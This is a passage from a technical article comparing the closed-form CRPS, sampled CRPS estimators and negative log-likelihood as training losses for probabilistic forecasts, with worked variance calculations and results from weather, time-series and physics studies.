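(1/M) Σᵢ εᵢ sign(xᵢ − y) − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |εᵢ − εⱼ|.

The exact slope is 2φ(z) − 1/√π, and its variance over correct forecasts is

e = 2/(π√3) − 1/π ≈ 0.049.

To find the noise that sampling adds, treat the fair estimator as an average over pairs of draws. Two quantities then determine the result, both averaged over observations: the sampling variance of the slope from one pair, which is about 0.250, and the covariance between the slopes from two pairs that share a draw, which is about 0.075. Counting the pairs gives an added variance of

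(vM − 2e)/(M(M − 1)), where v = 2/3 − 2/(π√3) ≈ 0.299.

| Draws M | Added to the variance for μ | Relative to the exact 0.333 | Added to the variance for σ | Relative to the exact 0.049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 100% | 0.250 | 507% |
| 4 | 0.167 | 50% | 0.091 | 186% |
| 10 | 0.067 | 20% | 0.032 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 2% | 0.003 | 6% |

Having few samples affects the scale, σ, most. With two draws, sampling doubles the variance of the slope for μ but multiplies the variance of the slope for σ by six. The exact slope for σ always lies between −0.56 and +0.23, so it varies little from case to case, but a single draw can contribute 2 or more in either direction. The fair score of two members is zero whenever the observation lies between them. For a correct forecast, this happens in a third of all cases, and the model then learns nothing about either parameter.

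Averaging the gradient over a batch of B cases divides both the exact variance and the added variance by B. The percentages in the table therefore hold for any batch size.

*Predictive variational inference* (2024) proves that a gradient built from such shifted and stretched draws is unbiased. Its estimator uses each draw in only one pair, which saves computation but adds noise. With 100 draws in 50 separate pairs, the added variance for σ is 0.005 instead of 0.003.

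The exact gradient is also less noisy in settings far from the Gaussian. In *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) train a language model that writes a number digit by digit. The model has no μ or σ, but its digit probabilities give the exact value of F at any threshold. They pick a few thresholds at random, compute the squared gap at each and differentiate it directly. They prove that this gradient never has a larger variance, in any parameter direction, than a matched estimator that uses the same random thresholds but samples two complete numbers from the model. Sampling can only add variance because the matched estimator, averaged over the sampled numbers, equals the direct gradient.

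Their method still has some noise because it samples thresholds, but the expected gradient is correct no matter how few it uses. In one experiment, training succeeded with only two of the 9,999 possible thresholds per observation.

### Few draws or few cases?

When each draw requires a network pass, a larger M leaves fewer passes for other training cases. A program that runs N passes per step can process N/M cases, and the variance of the average slope is M/N times the variance for one case. For μ, that variance is (M + 2)/(3N), which is lowest at the smallest possible M. For σ, it is 0.60/N with two draws, 0.55/N with three, 0.56/N with four and 1.10/N with sixteen.

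Two to four members per case are therefore the best choice for a correct Gaussian forecast, if the program uses the fair estimator and has enough independent cases. *U-Cast* likewise uses two members, and Bonev and colleagues use two and four in their later training stages. With the standard estimator, so few members would make the forecasts far too narrow.

A network that outputs μ and σ needs one pass per case, so the variances are 0.33/N for μ and 0.049/N for σ. It would match the noise of two-member training with a quarter as many passes for μ and a twelfth as many for σ. These ratios assume that a pass through either network takes the same amount of compute.

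Experiments on trained models suggest that the benefit of more samples levels off quickly. *VAEneu* (2024) trained a time-series model with different sample sizes on three data sets. More samples generally improved the CRPS, but 4 to 32 were enough for good results without slowing the training steps much. With one sample, its loss reduces to the absolute error, as the standard estimator does, so part of the improvement probably came from less bias rather than less noise. In a similar test on San Francisco Bay Area traffic, *CLOVER* found that reducing the number of samples barely changed the training or validation scores.

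### Projecting a distribution instead of its samples

The clearest measured saving comes from ProbHardE2E, the method in *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints*. It handles forecasts that must satisfy exact rules, such as regional visitor numbers adding up to the national total or a simulated fluid conserving mass. A network that predicts each quantity separately usually breaks such rules.

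A projection fixes this by moving the forecast to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. Suppose a network predicts 100,000 visitors for a country and 60,000 and 50,000 for its two regions. The regions add up to 10,000 more than the total. If all three numbers count equally, the projection raises the total by a third of this excess and lowers each region by the same amount, which gives 103,300, 56,700 and 46,700 to the nearest hundred.

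An earlier method, HierE2E, applies this step to every sample during training. ProbHardE2E applies it to the parameters of the distribution. In the example, the corrected total is

(2 × total + region 1 + region 2)/3.

This is a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is also Gaussian. If the original forecasts are independent and have standard deviations of 6,000, 3,000 and 3,000, the variance of the corrected total, in thousands squared, is (4 × 36 + 9 + 9)/9 = 18. Its standard deviation is therefore about 4,200, and the same calculation gives 3,000 for each region. The program can then insert each quantity's μ and σ into the Gaussian formula and add the resulting scores to get the training loss.

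In matrix form, a linear rule Au = b turns the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ into

μ̂ = Pμ + c and Σ̂ = PΣPᵀ,

where the matrix P and the vector c depend on the rule and on how the projection weights the quantities. Equal weights are one option. The default version gives less certain quantities larger corrections, which in the example would move the total to 106,700 and the regions to 58,300 and 48,300.

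For linear rules, the result is exact only when weighted sums of the forecast variables belong to the same distribution family as the variables themselves. Gaussian forecasts meet this condition. Independent logistic or Laplace forecasts do not, because their sums are not logistic or Laplace, even though each distribution has a closed-form CRPS.

*End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* compares training with the formula to training with 100 samples per step. Sampling made each epoch, or round of training, take 3.3 to 4.6 times as long. The tests covered five sets of related time series, with 57 to 555 series each, and physical equations, such as the heat equation, solved on a grid of 100 points in space and 100 in time. For the equations alone, sampling took 3.5 to 3.6 times as long.

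ProbHardE2E takes about twice as long as the same network without constraints, while the sampled version takes roughly seven to nine times as long as that network. The sampled version is far less than 100 times slower because all the samples share one network pass and the computer can process many of them in parallel.

Most of this saving probably comes from not projecting the samples, and only a little from the formula for the score. The timings do not separate the two changes, so this estimate rests on counting operations. In the largest data set, multiplying one sample of 555 values by a full 555 × 555 matrix takes about 308,000 multiplications, or 31 million for 100 samples. Sorting the 100 samples for each series, which is the main work in estimating the score, takes about 370,000 steps in total. Even without the closed form, a program could avoid projecting each sample by projecting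 the parameters once and then drawing 100 samples from the resulting Gaussian.

The next table compares the accuracy of the two approaches. HierE2E uses the same kind of network and the same equally weighted projection, but applies the projection to samples. The table gives scores in thousandths and their variation over five training runs.

| Data set | Series | ProbHardE2E, equal weights | HierE2E |
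|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 57 | 28.6 ± 6.5 | 50.5 ± 20.6 |
| Tourism | 89 | 82.4 ± 6.6 | 103.1 ± 16.3 |
| Tourism-L | 555 | 156.4 ± 9.4 | 161.3 ± 10.9 |
| Traffic | 207 | 60.6 ± 7.8 | 41.8 ± 7.8 |
| Wiki | 199 | 215.8 ± 16.9 | 216.5 ± 26.7 |

ProbHardE2E has the lower average on four of the five sets, but on Tourism-L and Wiki the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and on Traffic ProbHardE2E is clearly worse. The comparison also does not isolate the formula's effect, because the ProbHardE2E team tuned the training settings and HierE2E minimises a sampled quantile loss. It shows that training can be faster without losing accuracy, but it does not show that the exact score improves forecasts.

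### When the rule is not linear

A non-linear projection turns a Gaussian into some other distribution, usually one without a convenient formula. In that case, ProbHardE2E replaces the projection T with its linear approximation at the mean μ. It solves the constraint for the mean and treats the result as a Gaussian with mean T(μ) and covariance JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the original covariance and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of T at μ. The closed-form score is exact for this Gaussian but only approximates the score of the true projected distribution.

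The tangent approximation can give the wrong score when the constraint is that rainfall cannot be negative. Projecting draws onto this constraint sets negative values to zero, which produces the censored Gaussian described earlier. With μ = 1 mm and σ = 2 mm, the mean already satisfies the constraint and the slope of the projection there is 1, so the tangent approximation leaves the Gaussian unchanged. On a dry day, this Gaussian scores 0.66 mm, whereas the correct score, from the censored Gaussian, is 0.59 mm. The approximation works best when σ is small compared with the distance over which the projection's slope changes.

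The method still needs some sampling. For inequality rules, the software that solves the projection does not supply the full matrix J, so the program estimates the variance from repeated runs with random changes to the input. Samples from the approximate Gaussian can also break a non-linear rule. The method can project individual samples after training to guarantee valid forecasts, but their distribution then differs from the one used to compute the training loss.

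The approximation was still useful in training. One test used an equation for flow through a porous material, with conservation of mass as a non-linear constraint. On the mildest version, the default ProbHardE2E reached a CRPS of 8.6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 19.0 × 10⁻⁴ for a model that applied the constraint only after training. Both models trained on the CRPS, so this gain comes from including the constraint in training.

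### Wind forecasts that came out the same

Hakvoort and colleagues isolated the effect of the formula using a linear model that corrects a 48-hour wind forecast for Dutch weather stations and outputs a truncated Gaussian. They trained 1,000 such models with either the closed form or samples, keeping all other settings the same. The two groups had nearly identical scores, both on the ordinary CRPS and on a version that counts only wind speeds above 12 metres per second. The researchers ran this check because the rest of their study used weighted scores, few of which have a closed form.

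The noise calculation suggests why the results were so similar. For each observation, they drew 250 values for the distance term and a further 250 to pair with them in the spread term:

(1/250) Σᵢ (|xᵢ − y| − ½|xᵢ − xᵢ′|).

This estimator is unbiased, so training with samples leads to the same optimum as training with the formula. For a correct Gaussian forecast without truncation, it adds only 0.8% to the variance of the gradient for μ and 4.6% to that of the gradient for σ. The models trained on batches of 256 cases out of more than 23,000, and the choice of batch made the gradient vary far more than the samples did.

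Their estimator uses its draws inefficiently. The fair estimator, using all pairs of the same 500 draws, would add only 1.2% for σ, but with so many draws the difference hardly matters. The experiment provides little evidence about training with two or four samples, where the calculated sampling noise exceeds the natural variation in the slope for σ. Hakvoort and colleagues report that training was also stable with 100 samples, and that they chose 250 for fast and consistent convergence.

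Their neural networks converged less stably than the linear models, so the team increased the number of samples to 1,000, the most that kept training times reasonable. Identically configured networks still differed noticeably in skill, so the team averaged the forecasts of ten networks to get consistent results. They attribute this variation to the random batches, the random starting weights and the samples used to estimate the score. The formula would have removed only the variation due to the samples.

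Hakvoort and colleagues also caution that sampling may have hidden differences between distributions. They expected heavy-tailed families to predict storms better than the truncated Gaussian, but the choice of family made no consistent difference. One possible reason they give is that samples rarely fall in the tails, which makes the gradients there noisy. With 250 draws, there is a 78% chance that none exceeds the forecast's 99.9th percentile, and with 1,000 draws the chance is still 37%. Most sets of draws would therefore provide little information about a shape parameter that mainly affects such extreme values. A closed form includes the whole tail in every evaluation.

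The comparison of 1,000 models cannot settle this question, because a truncated Gaussian has no separate parameter for its tail. The formula also can't make up for a shortage of storms in the data. Only about 235 training observations exceeded 15.4 metres per second, and they would be the main evidence about the tail with either loss. Hakvoort and colleagues offer two other explanations: ten-minute average winds may suit the truncated Gaussian, or the choice of distribution may matter less than the choice of model and loss.

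## Likelihood needs no samples either, so why train on this score?

The closed-form CRPS makes sampling unnecessary, but so does the negative log-likelihood, the usual loss for fitting a distribution in statistics. For a Gaussian forecast it is

NLL = log σ + z²/2 + ½ log(2π),

which a program can evaluate without even computing Φ. The logistic and Student's t distributions have similarly simple likelihoods. A mixture of K Gaussians needs only K densities, whereas its exact CRPS needs K² terms. Likelihood even covers the mixture of a truncated normal and a truncated log-normal, whose CRPS has no closed form.

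When a model outputs μ and σ, the likelihood needs no samples either, so avoiding them is no reason to prefer the CRPS. The CRPS and the negative log-likelihood are both strictly proper, so with unlimited data and the right family of distributions they lead to the same forecast. They differ when the data contain outliers, when the family is wrong, or when data are scarce.

### How each loss reacts to a large error

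The slopes of the Gaussian likelihood loss are −z/σ for μ and (1 − z²)/σ for σ. The CRPS slopes, derived earlier, are 1 − 2Φ(z) and 2φ(z) − 1/√π. The table compares them at σ = 1. For any other width, the likelihood slopes are the table's values divided by σ, while the CRPS slopes stay the same.

| z | Likelihood, slope for μ | CRPS, slope for μ | Likelihood, slope for σ | CRPS, slope for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
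| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.23 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.68 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.00 | −8 | −0.56 |
| 10 | −10 | −1.00 | −99 | −0.56 |

The ratios within a column matter more than the absolute sizes, because many training programs rescale the gradient. Offsetting the upward push on σ from one day with z = 10 takes 99 days with z = 0 under likelihood, but only two or three under the CRPS.

A small σ makes the contrast larger. Suppose a network early in training forecasts 20 °C with σ = 0.1 °C, and the actual temperature is 23 °C. Then z = 30, and the likelihood slopes are −300 for μ and −8,990 for σ. The CRPS slopes are still −1 and −0.56.

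*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* trains models to learn how a physical system moves, some of them on long forecasts in which each prediction becomes the input for the next. On every chaotic system tested, training on these forecasts with the likelihood produced gradients too large for the computer to represent. The same training with the CRPS remained stable. According to the paper, the bounds apply only to the slopes of the score, and the network and the repeated predictions can still amplify those slopes.

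Outliers also change the forecast that training converges to. Maximizing likelihood sets a Gaussian's variance to the mean squared error, which a few huge errors can dominate. Suppose temperature errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, except on the 1% of days when a faulty sensor raises it to 20 °C. With the correct μ, maximizing likelihood gives σ = 2.82 °C, 41% too wide for the normal days, while minimizing the CRPS gives 2.04 °C.

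Large errors can also occur without a faulty sensor. In one simulation in the same paper, a point moves around a loop at varying speed, and about 82% of the training samples come from the slow stretches. The models made larger errors on the fast stretches, and as a result those trained by likelihood overestimated the noise everywhere. The CRPS-trained models estimated it close to its true value.

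Much of this fragility comes from the Gaussian and not from likelihood as such. For Student's t, the likelihood slopes are

−(ν + 1)z/(σ(ν + z²)) for μ and (1/σ)(1 − (ν + 1)z²/(ν + z²)) for σ.

For a Student's t distribution with ν = 4, σ = 1 and z = 10, the slopes of the negative log-likelihood for μ and σ are −0.48 and −3.81, compared with −10 and −99 for the normal. The slope for μ shrinks towards zero as the error grows, so extreme observations have less influence under this likelihood than under the CRPS. For the logistic distribution, the likelihood slope for μ is (1 − 2F(z))/σ, which is the CRPS slope divided by σ. Someone worried about outliers can therefore keep training on likelihood and change the distribution.

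### Weak tails, asymmetric penalties and large scales

The CRPS is robust because it gives little weight to the tails, which is a drawback if the extreme values are real. Suppose the sensor in the example above is sound, so the extreme temperatures are real. Errors above 10 °C then occur about once every 160 days. The Gaussian fitted by likelihood predicts one every seven years, and the Gaussian fitted by the CRPS predicts one every 3,000 years.

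This follows from the definition of the CRPS, in which the penalty for a wrong probability at a threshold is the square of its difference from the true probability. Forecasting a 0.01% chance of an event whose true chance is 1% adds a penalty of about 0.0001 per degree, as does forecasting 51% when the true chance is 50%. For the same yes-or-no events, the logarithmic score penalizes the first error about 180 times as much as the second.

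The shape parameter ξ, which controls the tail of an extreme value distribution, is hard to learn for the same reason. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) fitted such distributions to peak wind speeds with both losses. Near its minimum, the CRPS rose less sharply than the negative log-likelihood as ξ changed, so the data constrained ξ less.

The two losses also differ in which wrong width they penalize more. As shown earlier, halving the true width of the 2 °C forecast adds 0.09 °C to the expected CRPS, and doubling it adds 0.18 °C. The expected likelihood loss rises by 0.81 for the halved width but only 0.32 for the doubled one. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that in every scale family the CRPS penalizes a forecast that is too narrow less than one that is too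 wide by the same factor. The likelihood loss penalizes the wide forecast less for the Gaussian, Laplace and gamma families, among others, but more for the inverse gamma.

The logarithmic score and the CRPS rank real forecasters differently. In the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of competing epidemic forecasts, one forecaster ranked sixth by the logarithmic score and second by the CRPS, and another ranked fourth and eighth, respectively. Forecasters with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS.

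The two scores also differ when some quantities vary much more than others. The CRPS is in the units of the data, so the penalty for a given relative error is proportional to σ. Halving the forecast's width raises the expected CRPS by 0.09 °C at a station where σ is 2 °C, but by only 0.009 °C where σ is 0.2 °C. If a model is trained on the average CRPS over both stations, correcting this error at the first station reduces the loss ten times as much as correcting it at the second. The same error raises the expected likelihood loss by 0.81 at either station.

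Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, point out an awkward consequence for maps. If one hides each measuring station in turn and predicts it from the others, isolated stations have the most uncertain predictions. They therefore dominate the average CRPS, although most of the data come from places where stations are close together. As a remedy, they propose a scaled CRPS, which in lower-is-better form is

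E|X − y|/E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

This score is proper and has a closed form for the Gaussian, and the weight it gives to a small relative mistake does not depend on σ. For large errors, its slope in σ grows in proportion to |z|, so its sensitivity to outliers is between those of the other two losses. A simpler remedy is to divide each station's CRPS by a constant chosen in advance, such as the station's historical standard deviation.

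The weighting by scale is sometimes desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where removing the weighting would give extra importance to people in small counties. An electricity supplier may likewise care about the size of its errors in megawatts, wherever they occur.

### How much data does the CRPS waste when the model is right?

When the Gaussian model is correct, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples. The price of using the CRPS instead can be calculated. For any loss of this kind, the variance of a fitted parameter from n observations is approximately

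V/(nH²),

where V is the variance of the loss's slope and H is the average rate at which that slope changes with the parameter. Noisy slopes make the estimate less certain, and a sharply curved loss makes it more certain.

For the location, the slope 1 − 2Φ(z) has variance 1/3, as found earlier. It changes with μ at the rate 2φ(z)/σ, and the average of φ(z) over Gaussian z is 1/(2√π), so H = 1/(σ√π). The variance of the estimate is therefore

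(1/3) · πσ²/n = 1.047σ²/n.

Maximum likelihood gives σ²/n. The ratio of the two, called the efficiency, is 3/π, or 95.5%.

For the scale, the slope 2φ(z) − 1/√π has variance 2/(π√3) − 1/π. It changes with σ at the rate 2z²φ(z)/σ, whose average is 1/(2σ√π). The variance of the estimate is

(8/√3 − 4)σ²/n = 0.619σ²/n,

against 0.5σ²/n for maximum likelihood, which is an efficiency of about 81%. The errors in μ and σ are uncorrelated because the Gaussian is symmetric. To match likelihood's precision, the CRPS needs 5% more data for the centre and 24% more for the width.

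A simulation by Jordan and colleagues provides a rough check on this calculation. They drew 500 values from a Gaussian with μ = −1 and σ = 2, fitted a Gaussian to them with each loss, and repeated this 1,000 times. The calculation predicts a typical error in σ of 0.063 for likelihood and 0.070 for the CRPS. This is consistent with their results, which they report as slightly less variable for likelihood.

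Maximum likelihood does better here even when forecasts are scored by the CRPS. Fitting μ and σ from a finite sample raises the expected CRPS of future forecasts above the unavoidable minimum, and this increase is 8.5% larger with minimum-CRPS fitting than with maximum likelihood. The difference is tiny in absolute terms. With 40 observations and σ = 2 °C, minimum-CRPS fitting adds 0.019 °C to the unavoidable 1.13 °C, and maximum likelihood adds 0.018 °C.

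The CRPS loses more efficiency when σ varies widely between cases. Suppose a model has to learn a single temperature correction for all stations, and σ is 0.5 °C at half of them and 5 °C at the rest. Likelihood weights the stations by 1/σ², which is optimal, while the CRPS weights them by 1/σ, which gives the noisy ones too much influence. Its efficiency drops from 95.5% to 57%. If the model instead has to learn a single factor that multiplies every station's σ, the efficiency drops from 81% to 48%. Dividing each station's loss by a typical σ for that station would recover much of the lost efficiency.

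Training on the CRPS can lose more efficiency when the model is more complicated. *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) fitted distributions for joint extremes at several places and found its CRPS estimates about half as efficient as maximum likelihood in a simple case. The paper uses the CRPS because the likelihoods of many such models take too long to compute.

### Temperature forecasts with the right and the wrong distribution

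These efficiencies assume that the family of distributions is correct. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, tested what happens when it is wrong. They corrected ECMWF's 50-member temperature forecasts for 11 stations in central Europe, using data from 2011 to 2016 and lead times from 6 to 96 hours. The location depended on the ensemble mean and the season, and log σ depended on the logarithm of the ensemble's standard deviation.

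They fitted Gaussian, logistic and Student's t models with both losses, separately for each of 311 combinations of station and lead time. They tested the models by dividing the record into ten parts and forecasting each part with a model fitted to the other nine. The test covered 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations.

At an Alpine station, Gaussian forecasts trained by likelihood were clearly wider at every lead time than those trained by CRPS. At some lead times, the likelihood forecasts' 90% intervals contained more than 90% of the observations, while the CRPS intervals contained fewer. With a Student's t distribution, the two losses gave almost the same forecasts, and both were much better calibrated than the Gaussian ones.

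A calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose the true distribution is logistic with scale 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.81, and a forecaster fits a Gaussian. With unlimited data, maximizing likelihood gives σ = 1.81, while minimizing the CRPS gives σ = 1.70. The table shows how many observations the resulting intervals would contain.

| Interval should contain | Gaussian fitted by likelihood | Gaussian fitted by CRPS |
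|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 66% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

The CRPS fit is better in the middle of the distribution and the likelihood fit is better in the tails. No Gaussian can be right in both places, so the choice of loss only determines where the error falls. A comparison based on 50% intervals would favour the CRPS, and one based on 99% intervals would favour likelihood.

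Averaged over all stations and lead times, models fitted by CRPS had the better CRPS, and models fitted by likelihood had the better logarithmic score. The choice of distribution had a more consistent effect than the choice of loss. The table gives the share of the 311 combinations in which a heavier-tailed model beat the Gaussian fitted with the same loss.

| Model and loss used for fitting | Better CRPS than the Gaussian | Better logarithmic score than the Gaussian |
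|---|---|---|
| Logistic, fitted by CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Logistic, fitted by likelihood | 76% | 82% |
| Student's t, fitted by CRPS | 80% | 93% |
| Student's t, fitted by likelihood | 86% | 97% |

The CRPS fits also had slightly lighter tails, with median degrees of freedom of about 11.5, compared with about 9 for the likelihood fits. One would expect this from a loss that gives extreme errors less weight.

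Gebetsberger and colleagues then simulated data with known coefficients. They generated 5,000 ensemble forecasts that resembled those at the Alpine station, drew the observations from logistic distributions, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. With a Gaussian model, both losses inflated the width to allow for the heavier tails, and likelihood inflated it more. With a logistic model, the median estimates under both losses matched the true coefficients, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less.

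They don't recommend either loss over the other, but suggest treating disagreement between the two as a warning that the distribution is wrong. This test takes little extra work, since both losses need only the same model and data. In the logistic example, the two fitted values of σ differ by about 6%, which a large data set would reveal. *Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood* (2018), a short summary by the same researchers, notes that their R package crch can fit these models with either loss.

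### Neural networks, judged by more than one score

Neural networks that output Gaussians show larger differences. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* trained six methods, including ProbHardE2E and an ordinary network without constraints, once with the CRPS and once with likelihood. It did this on each of four physics problems: the spread of heat, flow through a porous material, a quantity carried by a current, and a moving boundary between two phases, such as ice and water.

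CRPS training gave the lower CRPS in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The table shows three of the six methods, with scores in thousandths. HardC is an earlier method that applies the constraint to the mean forecast but leaves its uncertainty unchanged.

| Problem | Default ProbHardE2E: CRPS-trained / likelihood-trained | HardC: CRPS-trained / likelihood-trained | Unconstrained: CRPS-trained / likelihood-trained |
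|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.304 / 0.370 | 0.275 / 0.452 | 0.396 / 4.39 |
| Porous material | 2.01 / 2.65 | 1.785 / 1.667 | 2.02 / 2.43 |
| Current | 4.19 / 7.03 | 3.236 / 11.23 | 3.98 / 10.1 |
| Moving boundary | 7.52 / 7.85 | 14.432 / 14.539 | 9.51 / 10.2 |

The only exception is HardC on the porous material, where likelihood training gave a CRPS about 7% lower. The gaps range from almost nothing at the moving boundary to a factor of 11 for the unconstrained network on heat.

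This result alone is weak evidence about which loss is better in general, because the test uses the score that one group of models trained on. The mean squared error of the central forecast is a more independent measure. If anything, it should favour likelihood, since maximising a Gaussian likelihood with a constant width is equivalent to minimising squared error. CRPS training gave the lower squared error in 19 of the 24 comparisons, with one tie. In a harder set of 15 comparisons on the porous material, with a non-linear constraint, it gave both the lower CRPS and the lower squared error every time. For these networks, training on the CRPS evidently made the central forecast easier to learn as well.

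However, the squared error does not test the predicted uncertainty, and the main comparisons include no logarithmic scores. The paper recommends the CRPS over likelihood because the CRPS is a strictly proper scoring rule, but likelihood is one too. It also describes the CRPS as free of assumptions about the distribution. That is true of the definition, but a model that uses the Gaussian formula assumes a Gaussian distribution.

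Zheng and Sun (2024), in *MVG-CRPS*, report a similar pattern when forecasting several time series jointly. Their CRPS-type loss for joint Gaussians beat likelihood in 23 of 26 comparisons, losing twice on road traffic and once on exchange rates. But they too judged the forecasts by a CRPS, computed on the sum of all the series.

*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* reports results for both scores on recordings of a small robot that balances on one wheel. The next table shows the median scores for predictions one step ahead and the median error at the end of a 100-step forecast. Lower is better in every column, and the logarithmic scores are negative because the predicted densities exceed 1.

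| How the model trained | Logarithmic score | CRPS | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, from true states | −8.30 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| CRPS, from true states | −10.68 | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| Likelihood, from its own predictions | −8.01 | 0.363 | 0.031 |
| CRPS, from its own predictions | −0.66 | 0.411 | 0.021 |

When the models were trained from true states, training with the CRPS gave the better median on both scores, so its advantage did not come only from being evaluated on the score it was trained on. Among the less successful predictions, however, the likelihood-trained model had better logarithmic scores, where lower is better. A quarter of its scores were worse than −6.07, compared with −5.49 for the CRPS-trained model.

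When the models trained on their own predictions, the CRPS-trained model forecast more accurately over 100 steps than the likelihood-trained one, but its one-step predictions were worse on both scores. A quarter of its logarithmic scores were above 43, which means the forecast had put almost no probability where the observation fell. An average CRPS can look acceptable despite such failures. Someone who needs reliable one-step uncertainty would have reason to prefer the likelihood-trained model.

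### Where likelihood is the better loss

*A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026) argues that the logarithmic score should be the standard for both training and evaluation. Classifiers already train on it under the name cross-entropy, and squared-error regression is a special case of it, so using it everywhere would treat both kinds of prediction consistently. This argument doesn't address outliers, but the efficiency calculation supports using the logarithmic score when the distribution is well chosen.

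Likelihood sometimes avoids sampling where the CRPS requires it. In the robot model, the weights of the network's last layer are uncertain and follow a Gaussian distribution, so training has to average the loss over them. Because the Gaussian likelihood loss is quadratic in those weights, its average has an exact formula. The average CRPS has no such formula, so the researchers had to draw random weights.

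Likelihood's most important advantage is in handling quantities that depend on one another. If the temperatures in the two neighbouring towns from the beginning have a correlation of 0.9, ignoring it leaves the average CRPS unchanged but raises the expected likelihood loss by 0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A model trained on likelihood would therefore learn the correlation, while training on the average CRPS does not reward learning it. Zheng and Sun's loss is one way to include correlations in a CRPS-type score, but in their test with a known distribution, likelihood was more sensitive to a wrong correlation.

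The CRPS can also hide overfitting. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) kept training a network for 62 rounds after its likelihood loss on held-out data was at its best. That loss then rose by 0.046 nats, or 1.53%, while the CRPS rose by only 0.18%. Two further runs showed the same pattern. The paper warns against comparing the percentages directly, because the likelihood loss has no natural zero and scores four quantities jointly, whereas the CRPS scores each one separately and averages the results. It recommends watching the likelihood or a calibration test alongside the CRPS, since a flat CRPS does not rule out overfitting.

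A model trained on likelihood can still achieve a low CRPS. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (Frion, Drumetz and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on a combination of likelihood and squared error, and compares it with five recent forecasters on six data sets, including weather, solar power and road traffic. The network had the lowest CRPS on two data sets and the second lowest on the other four. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the competing models have entirely different designs.

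A joint likelihood becomes harder to compute as the number of quantities grows. For a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, the standard method takes about eight times as much computation when that number doubles. Frion and colleagues expect a CRPS-based loss to scale better than their likelihood for systems with many variables, and suggest it for future work.

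## When is it better to train on samples?

Training on samples works whenever a model can produce draws, so it suits cases where the closed-form formula doesn't exist or scores the wrong thing. The simplest case is a model that outputs a distribution whose shape doesn't fit the formula.

### When one peak is not enough

Suppose the true distribution is the earlier cold-front mixture, with equally likely peaks at 16 °C and 22 °C, each with σ = 1 °C. A model that can only output one Gaussian, trained on the exact CRPS with unlimited data, will learn μ = 19 °C and σ = 3.67 °C. This forecast assigns 32% probability to temperatures between 17.5 and 20.5 °C, but only 7% of days fall in that range.

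This fault raises the expected CRPS by only 4.5%, from 1.78 °C for the true distribution to 1.86 °C for the Gaussian. Someone who looked only at the score might think the model nearly perfect, but it would give a poor answer to a user who needs to know whether the front will have passed.

Sampling helps only if it lets the modeller replace the Gaussian with a more flexible distribution. Drawing samples from the Gaussian itself wouldn't help, because an unbiased sampled loss has the same optimum as the closed-form score.

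In *Learning calibrated probabilistic forecasts using Koopman mode decomposition*, Kent and Turner (2026) forecast a system with two resting points, like a ball that can settle in either of two valleys, starting from the ridge between them. Their network takes random noise as an extra input, so each run gives a different forecast, and they trained it on the CRPS estimated from such runs. Its forecasts split into two groups, one for each valley. When they instead averaged five networks that each predict a Gaussian, they got a single wide peak covering both valleys.

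Five Gaussians could in principle form two peaks, but these did not, probably because each network was trained separately, which involved the same compromise as in the temperature model. The test used one starting point, chosen to show the effect. On the system's ordinary starting points with noisy data, the five-network average had the better-calibrated spread, though it took about five times as much training.

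### Flexible shapes that keep an exact score

A modeller who needs two peaks can still use a closed-form score. They can have a network output the weights, centres and widths of a small Gaussian mixture, then train all the components together on the exact mixture score. In the cold-front example, two components are enough to reach 1.78 °C.

A histogram output makes fewer assumptions about shape. The modeller fixes a set of temperature bins, and the network gives each bin a probability. If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, F is a chain of straight lines and the CRPS integral is elementary. Over a bin of width w in which F rises from a to b, the contribution is

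- w(a² + ab + b²)/3 if the bin lies below the observation
- the same expression with 1 − a and 1 − b in place of a and b if it lies above.

The program splits the bin that contains the observation into two parts. For example, a forecast might put half its probability between 14 and 18 °C, none between 18 and 20 °C, and half between 20 and 24 °C. If 22 °C occurs, the program splits the last bin at 22 °C. The four resulting intervals contribute 0.33, 0.50, 0.79 and 0.04 °C, in order, for a score of 1.67 °C. The best single Gaussian scores 1.78 °C for the same observation.

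A histogram gives no probability to values beyond its outermost edges, so a record temperature may fall outside it. Narrow bins also need more data, though less than in likelihood training, because the CRPS gives credit for probability in neighbouring bins.

With quantile outputs, the modeller fixes the probabilities instead and the network learns the edges. The network might output the temperatures at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and be trained on the pinball loss. As shown earlier, the average pinball loss at evenly spaced levels is half the CRPS of the corresponding step distribution. For the cold front, the correct quantiles at levels 0.45 and 0.55 are 17.3 and 20.7 °C, so ten quantiles are enough to show the gap between the peaks. The network can keep the quantiles in order by outputting the lowest one and then the positive steps between them. The outermost levels again limit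 how the forecast can represent extremes.

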